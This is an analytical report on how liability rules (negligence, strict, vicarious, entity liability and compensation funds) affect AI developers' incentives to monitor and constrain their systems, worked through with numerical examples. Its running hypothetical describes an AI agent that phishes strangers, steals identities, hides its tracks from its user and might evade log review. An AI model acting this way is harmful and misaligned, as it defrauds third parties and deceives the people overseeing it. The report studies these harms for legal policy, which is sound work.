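# How liability rules affect AI developers' incentives to oversee their systems

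## The five liability designs and what developer oversight means

Liability law determines who pays when one party's activity injures another. In the United States most of it is tort law, the rules under which an injured person can sue for money. Tort law covers AI developers by default, but how well it covers them is disputed. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that ordinary negligence, which makes careless parties pay, is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and that most legal scholars have thought it a poor fit. Four other designs would change who pays or what a victim must prove. Under strict liability, the developer would pay even if it had been careful. Under vicarious liability, the party for whom the AI system acts would be liable for its wrongs, as an employer is for an employee's. Entity liability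 would make the AI system itself pay, and a compensation fund would pay victims from a common pool.

The choice of liability rule affects who pays for harm and also how strong a reason a company has to oversee its AI systems, since a company that expects to pay for the harm they cause has more reason to oversee them. This company is usually the developer, which trains the model. The deployer, which uses the model in a product or business, may be the same firm or one of its customers.

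A hypothetical case from *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) shows how the five designs differ. A user tells an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks on its own, to start a profitable internet business. The agent works out that the easiest way is to send phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords and personal details, and steal the recipients' identities. It also covers its tracks, so a reasonably careful user would neither prevent nor detect the fraud. The victims are strangers to both the user and the developer. Weil stresses this feature of such cases because strangers, unlike dissatisfied customers, have no market leverage over the company, since they have no business to take elsewhere.

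### What the developer could have done

Oversight means the developer's work of monitoring its systems in use, interpreting why they act as they do, and constraining what they can do.

In the phishing case, monitoring could mean reviewing usage logs. Many developers keep their models on their own servers and give customers access through an API, an interface that carries requests and answers and can record both. A person or a second model reviewing this agent's logs might find thousands of near-identical messages to strangers, each made to look as if it came from a bank. The agent has deceived its user, who sees only what it reports back. The developer has a better chance of detecting the phishing because it can see the messages themselves, though a sufficiently devious agent might evade that review too. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained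 system, loses this access because the model then runs on other people's machines.

To interpret the agent's behaviour, researchers would look at its internal activity, the numbers the model computes between receiving an instruction and acting on it. If a log shows that the agent sent an email, internal activity might show that the agent represented the email as a deception while drafting it. It might also help establish whether the fraud was specific to one task or came from a general tendency to take the easiest route to any goal, which would matter a good deal to the developer's other customers.

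Constraints limit what the agent can do. The developer can train the model to refuse to impersonate a bank, or require a person's approval before it sends bulk mail. It can also restrict access. Ramakrishnan discusses a developer that makes users verify their identity before they can use a version of the model with dangerous abilities. Oversight also burdens the developer. It must pay reviewers, researchers who study internal activity could be improving the product instead, and a limit that stops phishing will also block some honest newsletters.

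### Deterrence and compensation

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists at least three purposes of tort law: compensating people for injuries, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. Deterrence is the one that bears on oversight, because a firm spends on safety when doing so lowers its expected liability by more than the amount spent.

In a hypothetical example, a phishing campaign of this kind costs its victims $2 million, and without log review the developer expects a one-in-five chance of such a campaign each year. The expected harm is therefore $400,000 a year. A review that costs $150,000 halves the chance, which reduces the expected harm to $200,000. A developer that must pay for all the harm buys the review because it saves $200,000 by spending $150,000. If only half of the losses lead to a successful claim, the review still prevents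 $200,000 of expected harm but saves the developer only $100,000, so a developer that considered only its own finances would not buy it.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that, when liability depends on carelessness, a developer that takes precautions can lower both the risk that its system injures someone and the risk that a court finds the developer at fault if its system does injure someone.

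How well a liability design compensates victims is separate from how strongly it encourages oversight. A fund financed from general taxes could repay every phishing victim within a month without changing the developer's costs. A fine equal to the victims' losses, payable to the state, would give the developer a strong reason to buy the review, but the victims would get nothing.

### Five answers to the phishing case

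Negligence, or fault-based liability, is the current law. A victim who sues the developer for negligence must ordinarily prove that the developer owed the victim a duty of care (duty), that it took less than reasonable care (breach), that this caused the injury (causation), and that the injury is of a kind the law recognises (damages). To prove causation, the victim must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the two are closely enough connected, which usually means that the developer could have anticipated harm of this sort.

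The phishing victims can prove damages with their bank statements, but it is harder to show that the developer owed them a duty of care. Everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people's bodies or property, but courts have mostly refused to extend that duty to purely financial losses between strangers. Ramakrishnan's example is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which New York's highest court denied recovery to a lender that had relied on accountants' careless audit report. He then considers a case very close to Weil's, in which a model defrauds someone to keep its user's online business profitable, and concludes that under orthodox doctrine even a careless developer would owe the victim nothing. He calls such gaps remedial black holes and wants courts to close them. Two years earlier, he and his co-authors thought it plausible that existing law would hold a careless developer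 liable for a similar agent, one that hacks into bank accounts after its user tells it to make money, but courts have not settled the question.

Even where a duty exists, the victim must identify what the developer did wrong. Weil reads current Rhode Island law as requiring proof that the developer omitted a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury, and he doubts that victims could always prove this. For example, a victim might show that the developer should have reviewed its logs every week. But if the agent did all its damage in two days, a weekly review might have come too late, and the claim would then fail on causation. Ramakrishnan would make breach easier to prove with a malfunction doctrine, under which a jury could infer that the developer was careless from clearly faulty behaviour by the model.

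The developer pays if the claim succeeds; otherwise the victims bear the loss, unless they can recover from someone else. Beforehand, the developer can take due care, the level of precaution that a court will treat as reasonable. It therefore matters which kinds of oversight courts know to ask about. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that industry custom has great weight because courts generally treat a departure from common safety practice as strong evidence of negligence.

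Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it causes, even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a neighbour who keeps a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour owes you compensation, however good the cage was. American courts apply this rule to activities they class as abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite, and they are slow to add new ones. Strict developer liability for AI would therefore probably need legislation, such as Rhode Island's bill SB 358, which Weil helped to design. Under a pure version of the rule, the phishing victims would sue the developer and have to prove only that its agent caused their losses. Even that can be difficult, since people whose passwords have leaked may never learn that an AI system was involved. The developer could reduce the damages it owes only by causing less harm, either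 through better oversight or through a lower activity level, that is, by offering the agent to fewer people or for fewer tasks.

Vicarious liability is modeled on employment. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while on the job, the employer owes damages even if it made no mistake in choosing or training the driver. Some scholars would treat an AI agent as the driver and its user or developer as the employer. The phishing victims would then have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that the agent was acting within the scope of its task. Fraud easily meets the first condition. The second depends on the facts. Ramakrishnan thinks that an agent that defrauds a stranger on an unrelated matter while shopping for party supplies is probably acting outside its task, whereas the phishing emails were the agent's way of building the business it had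 been told to build. The developer pays only if the law treats it as the employer, which is hard to do once a user has downloaded the model and runs it alone. A developer treated as the employer would pay less by keeping the agent from committing torts on the job.

Under entity liability, the victims would sue the agent itself. No legal system allows this yet. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes current law as treating AI systems everywhere as objects, which cannot owe damages, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that no AI system has received legal personhood. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest sketch of how entity liability could work. It borrows from maritime law, in which a claimant can sue a ship, and a court can have it seized and sold if its owners fail to appear. It also borrows from Roman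 law, in which a slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave's business dealings and owed creditors no more than the fund held. An AI agent would similarly need registered capital or insurance before it could trade. The phishing victims would prove that the agent wronged them and collect from that capital, and the court could order the agent's software shut down.

Whether the developer has anything at stake then depends on who supplied the money. The developer can lose at most the sum it put in, and if the user supplied the money, the developer pays nothing whether or not it oversees the system. Leibo and colleagues mainly consider agents whose owners cannot be found, and they assume that other rules constrain the makers of the underlying models. Part of the appeal is that the law might deter the agent itself, since an agent with property has something to lose. In *Should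 AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) objects that companies would use such entities as a shield, letting them take risks the companies themselves would avoid and letting them fail when things went wrong. The objection depends on the entity being judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages.

A compensation fund pays victims without requiring them to sue anyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) likens liability to a stick that deters, and no-fault compensation to a net that catches victims quickly without assigning blame. The phishing victims would file a claim showing a loss of the kind the fund covers. Depending on the scheme, they might not need to name the model. The money would come from the public or from a levy on the industry, and the effect on the developer depends on how the scheme sets that levy. If every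 developer pays the same amount, reviewing logs doesn't change what any of them owes. If the levy is based on revenue, a developer pays less by selling less. Only experience rating, which ties each firm's levy to its own accident record or measured risk, returns to the firm some of the money that its oversight saves the fund.

### Mixtures, and the evidence about them

Actual legal systems combine these designs. Product liability, the law on defective goods, is strict in some parts and close to negligence in others. The victim must show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury. In principle the seller's carelessness is irrelevant, but it can matter when courts decide whether a product is defective. Liability is strict when a product departs from its maker's design, as when a bottle leaves the factory cracked. If the complaint concerns the design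 itself, many courts weigh its risks against its usefulness and the cost of a safer alternative, which Ramakrishnan considers very close to negligence. Other courts ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect, an awkward test when the victim never bought it. The phishing agent looks more like a bad design than a cracked bottle, so its victims might benefit less from strict liability than the law's reputation suggests. It is also unsettled whether software counts as a product, though a federal trial court in Florida held in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot does. Even if software is a product, the doctrine covers only products that someone has sold or distributed, so it doesn't apply to a model that a developer uses only internally.

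A developer usually faces several liability rules at once. In the United States, the same chatbot can already lead to negligence claims and, in some courts, product liability claims. Vicarious liability also depends on negligence when the employee's wrong was a careless one. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a bill for legislators that would add strict liability and leave existing claims in force. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that different uses of AI and different harms call for different rules, including negligence, product liability, strict liability and schemes that legislatures create. The rule that changes a developer's decision about hiring log reviewers may not be the rule under which most victims are compensated.

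There are several kinds of evidence on how such rules affect oversight, and most of it comes from outside AI. Economic models start with assumptions about what a firm knows, what precautions cost and what the firm must pay, and derive how much care it would take. They can show exactly which assumption a conclusion depends on, but not whether that assumption holds for real firms. Much of the argument about entity liability, which nobody has tried on an AI system, relies on these models.

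Statistical studies measure what firms did. The most informative ones use natural experiments, in which a change in law affected some firms but not others, so researchers can compare the two groups. They are less useful here because the firms work in other industries, with hazards that engineers understand better than anyone yet understands AI agents. Case histories, such as those of nuclear power or vaccines, can follow a rule through years of decisions by companies, insurers and legislators, but they can't show what would have happened under another rule. Laboratory experiments can, because the experimenter assigns the rule at random, but a student with a few dollars to lose is only a rough stand-in for a company. Mock juries help with the narrower question of how ordinary people judge fault when a machine did the harm.

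The conduct of AI developers and their insurers is the most direct evidence, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because a developer that adds safeguards after a lawsuit may be responding to the suit, its customers, bad publicity or the prospect of regulation, and often to several at once. The texts of laws and bills show which precautions a court would have to reward and which it could ignore, and a developer's lawyers can read them before the first case comes to trial.

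## Economic models of negligence and strict liability

Economists who compare negligence with strict liability usually start from a model with one injurer, who can spend money to make an accident less likely. In the standard form, given in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), the injurer spends an amount x on care, and an accident that causes harm h then happens with probability p(x). Each further dollar of care lowers this probability, but by less than the one before. The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h, and the best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. Shavell assumes that injurer and victim are strangers, that both are risk neutral, and that damages equal the harm. The injurer must also be able to pay the damages, and even a rich developer might be unable to after a catastrophe.

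Under strict liability, the injurer pays for its own care and for any harm. Its expected cost, x + p(x)h, is the same as society's, so it chooses x*. Under negligence, if courts set due care at x*, an injurer that spends x* owes nothing if an accident happens, so it gains nothing by spending more. If it spent less, it would be liable, and its expected cost would be at least x* + p(x*)h, which is more than x*. It therefore chooses x* again. A solvent injurer thus takes the same care under either rule if courts set due care correctly. Shavell credits this result to Brown's 1973 work.

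American lawyers call a simpler version of due care the Hand formula, after the judge Learned Hand. Under the formula, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the loss (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions the formula in discussing developers' duties and notes that it is disputed. To match the economic model, P has to be the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of the loss, since a precaution that leaves the risk unchanged is worth nothing, however large the loss.

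### A developer choosing how closely to monitor

In a hypothetical example, a solvent developer has an agent that could cause $100 million of harm to strangers in the coming year. Without monitoring, the risk of that harm is 10%. Reviewing logs costs $1 million and lowers the risk to 6%. Reviewing logs and commissioning an interpretability audit of the model's internal activity costs $3 million in total and lowers the risk to 3%. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

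| Monitoring | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's bill: strict liability | Developer's bill: negligence, audit is part of due care | Developer's bill: negligence, log review is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Log review | 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Log review and audit | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Log review with the audit has the lowest total cost, $6 million, made up of $3 million for oversight and $3 million in remaining expected harm. Both measures also pass the Hand formula, since log review costs $1 million and prevents $4 million of expected harm, and the audit costs another $2 million and prevents another $3 million. Under strict liability the developer pays for both oversight and harm, so it minimizes its own costs by adopting both measures. Under negligence it adopts both only if courts count the audit as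 due care. If courts require only log review, the audit would cost the developer $2 million and save it nothing. The developer would then do only log review, leaving third parties to bear $6 million of expected harm instead of $3 million.

Courts can also require too much oversight. Suppose they required a continuous audit that cost $5 million and left a risk of 2.5%. The total cost to society would be $7.5 million, more than with log review alone. The developer would still comply, because the audit would cost it $5 million, while it could expect to pay at least $6 million if it breached the standard.

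A good deal therefore depends on what courts can find out. Shavell points out that under strict liability a court needs to observe only the harm, whereas under negligence it must also work out the best level of care and observe the actual level. His example of a precaution that courts can't see is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Much of a developer's oversight is similarly hard to observe. A victim's lawyer can establish that the company employed log reviewers, but would find it harder to establish whether they were paying attention, or whether the researchers who ran an audit followed up an odd result. In the model, a developer liable only for negligence will skimp on whatever the court can't observe. A strictly liable developer has no such reason to skimp, since it pays for the resulting accidents whether or not the court can observe its precautions.

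Sources disagree about how much of this courts could see. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats the robustness of safeguards, the presence of human oversight and the choice of training constraints as concrete evidence of whether a developer met its duty. The Future of Life Institute argues, in effect, that victims can't get the proof they need, because information about design, training and safety choices stays inside a few laboratories. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of egregious behaviour will usually obtain enough evidence during a lawsuit, though at some expense. He cites the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after OpenAI's chatbot allegedly encouraged him. The complaint accuses the company of compressing months of planned safety evaluation into a week. That allegation concerns a decision by executives, which leaves more evidence than a tired reviewer missing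 something in the logs.

### Activity levels

The two rules create different incentives even when courts are perfectly informed. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed this by separating how carefully people act from how much they do the activity. Careful drivers still hit pedestrians occasionally, and the more they drive, the more often it happens. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for these accidents, so she ignores them when deciding whether to drive. Under strict liability, she pays for them, so she drives only when the trip is worth more to her than the harm she can expect to cause. For businesses, the effect works through prices. If careful taxi firms owe pedestrians nothing, their fares leave out the pedestrians' losses, and they sell too many rides.

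An injurer who engages in the activity z times gains a benefit of b(z). The socially optimal level of activity is where the benefit of engaging in it once more, b′(z), equals x* + p(x*)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm that remains despite it. Strict liability leads the injurer to choose this level, while a negligence rule leads it to continue until b′(z) falls to x*. The excess is greatest when p(x*)h is large, meaning that a lot of risk remains even with the best available care.

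In the monitoring example, suppose the developer spends $3 million on all the precautions it should take, and $3 million of expected harm remains. Selling the agent for a year would earn it $5 million before safety costs. Under negligence, the developer gains $2 million and releases the agent. Under strict liability, it would lose $1 million, so it keeps the agent off the market or finds a narrower, less risky use for it. If nobody else benefits from the agent, strict liability gives the better result, because the release would leave society $1 million worse off.

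Liability matters less when the victims are well-informed customers. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, diners who know how risky each restaurant is will pay more to eat at a clean one, so restaurants take care even without liability. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant can't charge more for better hygiene, so without liability it has no reason to spend more on it. Buyers of AI services seem more like these less informed diners, since they rarely see how carefully a developer reviews its logs. Strangers such as the phishing victims have even less influence on a developer's care, because they aren't its customers.

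Victims can also affect the risk, which somewhat weakens the case for strict liability. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both injurers and victims to choose the best level of activity, because each would have to bear the entire loss to do so. He concludes that strict liability, with a defence for cases where the victim was careless, is better when the injurer's activity matters more, and that negligence is better when the victim's activity matters more. People can learn to spot a phishing email, but they can hardly do without email or a bank account, so for phishing the developer's activity looks more important to control.

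### Inventing better precautions

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed set of precautions, but interpretability methods are young, and the incentive to improve them may matter more than the incentive to use the current ones. Suppose that $1 million of research would improve the audit enough to lower the remaining risk to 1% at the same running cost. A strictly liable developer's costs would fall from $6 million to $5 million ($3 million for care, $1 million for expected harm and $1 million for the research), so it would fund the work. If a developer already met the negligence standard, its costs would rise from $3 million to $4 million, and all the benefit would go to third parties.

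Research that made the existing audit $1.5 million cheaper would pay for itself under both negligence and strict liability, as long as courts required the audit. Negligence therefore gives developers a reason to make compliance cheaper but little reason to reduce the risk that remains after they comply. The inventor of an improved audit might profit if courts later made it part of due care and rivals had to buy it, but that depends on how quickly courts require more than current practice.

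Courts might be slow to raise the standard of care if they give custom the weight that van der Merwe and colleagues describe. If every developer reviews logs and none commissions audits, the first to commission one pays an extra $2 million and gets no legal credit for it. Audits can't become customary until several firms have paid for them on those terms. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic, because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and not merely by common practice. It also argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through tort law. If so, a published standard that recommended audits could make them part of due care before most firms had adopted them, and the pace of improvement would depend partly on who writes the standards.

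Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* concludes that making the enterprise pay for harm without proof of fault can, under certain conditions, give stronger incentives for safety innovation than negligence does. Logue would impose this liability through a federal compensation statute, and only for some uses of AI. For financial and legal advice given by AI, Logue mostly prefers existing tort and fiduciary duties.

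### Whether a release can itself be negligent

The best-developed debate about how these models apply to AI is between two law professors. Weil favours strict liability, while Ramakrishnan offers what he calls a qualified defence of negligence. They disagree first about activity levels.

Weil observes that when an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to be similarly narrow with AI. They would check whether a company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it. In a July 2026 manuscript, he adds that some failures come from emergent behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. In those cases,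 there is no precaution the developer ought to have taken. In the economic model, the harm from such failures is part of p(x*)h, the expected harm that remains when the developer takes due care.

Ramakrishnan quotes the manuscript's argument and rejects it. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can count as too much activity, he writes, but it is at least as natural to call it careless. Courts have sometimes treated similar decisions as careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone". Juries receive broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do, and these don't mention the economists' distinction between carelessness and too much activity. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself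 by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, a defence he thinks would invite punitive damages. The developers all said that they had taken reasonable precautions.

This shows that a developer can be liable in negligence for deciding to release a product, but negligence probably covers fewer such decisions than strict liability would. *Lance* concerned drugs that no patient should take. The agent in the example costs society $6 million and earns $5 million, a net loss but far less extreme than the drugs in *Lance*, and a jury that heard about the log review and the audit would probably find the developer careful. Ramakrishnan relies on social norms to bring such releases within negligence, arguing that people accept the ordinary risks of driving but don't accept unpredictability as an excuse for releasing a potentially dangerous AI system. Those norms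 may change as such systems become familiar.

Ramakrishnan makes a similar point against strict liability. The Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that courts often follow, excludes activities in common usage from the abnormally dangerous activities subject to strict liability, and he expects highly capable models to proliferate. Weil has argued that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not in common usage, at least with current technology, because it takes enormous computing resources. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues for dropping the requirement that an activity be uncommon. The economic model supports this, since the harm that remains after due care is no smaller when many people cause it.

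### Proving the cause

Weil thinks that the need to prove causation will often defeat negligence claims, because nobody can trace how a missing safety test led to a particular failure inside an opaque model. In the monitoring example, the risk of an accident is 6% after log review, and the audit would reduce it to 3%. If the developer skips the audit and an accident follows, the victim can show only a 50% chance that the audit would have prevented it, and civil courts ordinarily require more than that. Without better evidence about the particular accident, every such claim fails, and the developer pays only the $1 million for log review, even though the court agrees that it should have done the audit.

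Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rule when it would defeat the claims of a whole class of deserving victims. If a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This reasoning would let the victim's claim in the example reach a jury. If juries regularly drew the inference, log review alone would again cost the developer $7 million, so the developer would buy the audit.

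So the negligence columns in the table hold only where courts are lenient about causation. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the *Zuchowicz* formulation may be especially favorable to plaintiffs, but he finds milder versions throughout negligence law. He adds that judges tend to be lenient about causation when the evidence of fault is strong. Strict liability would remove fault from the case, at least officially, and he speculates that judges might then dismiss more claims for weak proof of causation.

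### The malfunction doctrine

Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, a victim could take a case to a jury without expert evidence if the model's behaviour was clearly faulty. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. The doctrine extends *res ipsa loquitur*, an old rule that lets juries infer negligence from the kind of accident that ordinarily results from it. Ramakrishnan's two main tests of a malfunction are whether the behaviour would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person had done it, as the phishing would be, and whether it violated a clear safety expectation. He proposes the doctrine partly because victims may struggle to find experts, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them and may still own shares in those companies.

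The effect on oversight depends on how juries treat careful developers. Suppose that after an accident, a jury has probability r of finding against a developer that only reviewed logs. If juries always clear a developer that also did the audit, its expected costs are $3 million with the audit and $(1 + 6r) million without it, so it pays for the audit once r exceeds one third. If juries can't tell the two developers apart and find against both equally often, the expected costs are $(3 + 3r) million and $(1 + 6r) million, and r must exceed two thirds. The doctrine therefore encourages oversight at a lower value of r when evidence of oversight helps the defence.

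Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, argues that the Third Restatement's definition of malfunction, a departure from what the maker intended, could discourage safeguards. An airbag is intended to open under specified physical conditions, so a passenger may be hurt even though it worked as intended. AI safety measures usually have a goal such as filtering harmful content, and any harmful content that gets through departs from that goal. A developer that adds a safeguard thus becomes strictly liable whenever the safeguard fails, however good it was, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax".

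Geistfeld would ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. Ramakrishnan lists departure from the developer's intentions as one possible definition of malfunction. Under negligence, that definition would hurt the developer less, because the developer could still show that it took care. Ramakrishnan's expectations test is closer to Geistfeld's, but it uses society's expectations and not only consumers', which matters for strangers who never see the warning. Their arguments may also influence the courts, since both men are Reporters for the American Law Institute's project on the subject, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

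### Benefits to outsiders

Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm it causes, but no developer collects all the benefit. In the release example, suppose the agent would give other people $4 million in benefits that the developer can't charge for. Releasing it would then make society $3 million better off. A strictly liable developer still expects to lose $1 million, so it doesn't release the agent, whereas under negligence it would.

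Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection, particularly for general-purpose models. One of his examples is a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack into a crypto wallet. Another is a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it may train the model to refuse far more often than is desirable. Strict liability does encourage oversight here, since refusals constrain the model, but some of that oversight harms users more than it benefits potential victims.

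Shavell answers that the state should subsidise activities with outside benefits and keep strict liability for their harms. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also proposes grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about whether its model answers questions about medicine doses, because the developer would receive the money either way. In the release example, too, a $4 million grant paid regardless of release would not affect the decision, but one conditional on release would turn a $1 million loss into a $3 million gain. A legislature might be able to set such conditions for a few important products, but hardly for each kind of question a chatbot receives.

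Negligence is also difficult to apply here, because someone must estimate the outside benefits, and the developer is the obvious source for that estimate. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns against presuming that developers can accurately predict good outcomes when their lawyers will argue that the developers could not have predicted the harm.

Some proposals would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that can attack infrastructure on its own seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would. He thinks any sensible line would depend on the same weighing of risks that negligence already requires. He is more open to strict liability for egregious malfunctions, because these are strong signs of carelessness.

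Rhode Island's SB 358, as Weil describes it, is also narrow, and it avoids several of these objections. The developer pays only if the system's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and only if neither the user nor an intermediary that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. The programming tutor's developer would owe nothing, because the hacker intended the theft. The bill also would not seem to cover a plausible but mistaken diagnosis that a careful doctor might make. For the phishing agent, the remaining difference between SB 358 and Ramakrishnan's approach is that SB 358 would make the developer pay even if it could prove it took reasonable care.

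### Several firms, one accident

SB 358 resembles residual manufacturer liability, in which the manufacturer pays for the accidents that happen even when everyone downstream has behaved properly. Users and deployers still have reason to be careful, and the developer has the incentives of strict liability for the remaining accidents. The rule works less well for accidents that both the user and the developer could have prevented. Suppose that the user could have foreseen the agent's conduct in half of the accidents in the monitoring example, and that the developer pays only for the other half. The developer's total costs are then $5 million with no monitoring, $4 million with log review and $4.5 million with both log review and the audit, so it stops at log review unless negligence claims cover the accidents the user could have foreseen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)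 concludes from Shavell's work that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in preventing it. Its example is a human supervisor who is liable for approving an agent's last step, while the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not.

Placing liability on the developer may have less effect than these calculations imply, because developers and deployers set prices together. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer whose deployers build products on its AI model, with and without liability for the developer. Liability directly raises safety investment, because accidents cost the developer money, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which leaves less to invest. Which effect is larger depends on the form of the accident costs. In one case, investment and profits don't change,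 and the developer charges higher access fees.

Higher fees can be desirable, since in Shavell's taxi example they are how strict liability reduces an excessive activity. Contracts that shift the liability itself are more damaging. The Future of Life Institute says that developers already use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies with little ability to test or fix the underlying model. If a deployer agrees to reimburse the developer for every claim, and has the money to do it, the developer in the monitoring example pays only for its own care. It then has no financial reason to pay for even the log review. The deployer now pays for the accidents, but it can't carry out the audit without access to the model's internal activity.

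## Economic models of defendants that cannot pay, including AI systems themselves

The case for strict liability in the monitoring example assumed a solvent developer. A defendant that can't pay the full damages is judgment-proof, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this changes its behaviour. If a defendant has assets of A, including any liability insurance, and causes a larger harm h, a court can take only A. The defendant therefore treats every harm above A as a harm of A. Under strict liability, its expected cost falls from x + p(x)h to x + p(x)A, so it spends too little on care.

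Negligence is more robust to limited assets. A defendant that takes due care owes nothing, so it compares the cost of due care with the assets it would risk by taking less care. It may therefore take due care even if its assets are well below the harm. Shavell found that negligence also fails, but only when assets drop below a critical level that is lower than the harm.

In the monitoring example, the possible harm was $100 million. The table shows the bill, in millions of dollars, for two developers that could not pay that much. The negligence columns assume that courts count the audit as part of due care.

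| Monitoring | Strict liability, assets of 5 | Negligence, assets of 5 | Strict liability, assets of 40 | Negligence, assets of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Log review | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Log review and audit | 3.15 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The developer with $5 million doesn't monitor under either rule, because even the cheapest precaution costs it more than it saves. The developer with $40 million only reviews logs under strict liability, but also pays for the audit under negligence. A developer needs more than about $67 million to choose the audit under strict liability, compared with about $33 million under negligence. Negligence again loses this advantage if courts accept log review as due care.

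Strict liability also controls activity levels less effectively when developers have limited assets. In the release example, the agent earned $5 million before safety costs, and society was better off without it. A developer with $5 million in assets would expect to pay only $0.5 million in damages, so it would release the agent unmonitored. Strangers would then bear $10 million of expected harm, most of it uncompensated.

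Later economists have questioned whether negligence is always the better rule for such defendants. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability is better if care costs money rather than effort. This is partly because the defendant would have lost the money in bankruptcy anyway, so spending it on care costs the defendant less than the amount spent. This makes little difference in the monitoring example, where it lowers the assets at which strict liability produces the audit from about $67 million to about $66 million. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, also dispute the standard view and describe a case in which negligence can be better for society than strict liability, worse, or no different. The ranking of the two rules is therefore less certain than the basic point that a defendant with little to lose takes too little care.

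### Suing the AI system instead of its developer

Entity liability can create this problem even when the developer is rich. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion sets up its agent as a legal person with $5 million of capital, and victims can sue only the agent. The developer can then lose only the $5 million, so it faces the same calculation as the poorer firm in the table. It stops monitoring, although it would have paid for the audit when victims could sue it directly.

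Companies already use separate legal entities in this way. Mendelson (2002), in *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, writes that lawyers regularly advise firms in risky businesses to form subsidiaries that shield the parent's assets. Courts can "pierce the veil" and make shareholders pay, but she describes their opportunities to do so as very limited. Economists have used pollution data to test how much these shields affect firms' behavior.

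In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) expects AI personhood to make the problem worse. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay, which he calls "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing. Engineers and developers would take the place of shareholders, building autonomy into their systems and then disclaiming control over them. He would rather strengthen existing law by imposing strict duties of oversight and requiring someone to set money aside for potential harms.

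The shield would be most damaging if the law granted personhood according to capability. On one common view, an AI system should gain more legal rights and duties as it becomes more autonomous, intentional or aware. *Examining Batenka's [Banteka's] Legal Personhood Framework for Models* points out that this would reward developers for making their systems more autonomous. A developer would be liable if its chatbot told a user how to bring down a power grid, but might be protected if a more autonomous model brought down the grid on its own.

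A hypothetical developer can sell either a simple assistant or an autonomous agent. The assistant earns $8 million a year and costs $2 million in care and remaining harm. The agent earns $9 million but has the risks in the monitoring example, which cost at least $6 million even with the audit. A fully liable developer sells the assistant, because it would keep $6 million from the assistant and at most $3 million from the agent. If only the agent qualifies as a person, with $5 million of capital, the developer can sell the agent unmonitored and expect to keep $8.5 million, even though the agent's expected harm of $10 million is more than it earns.

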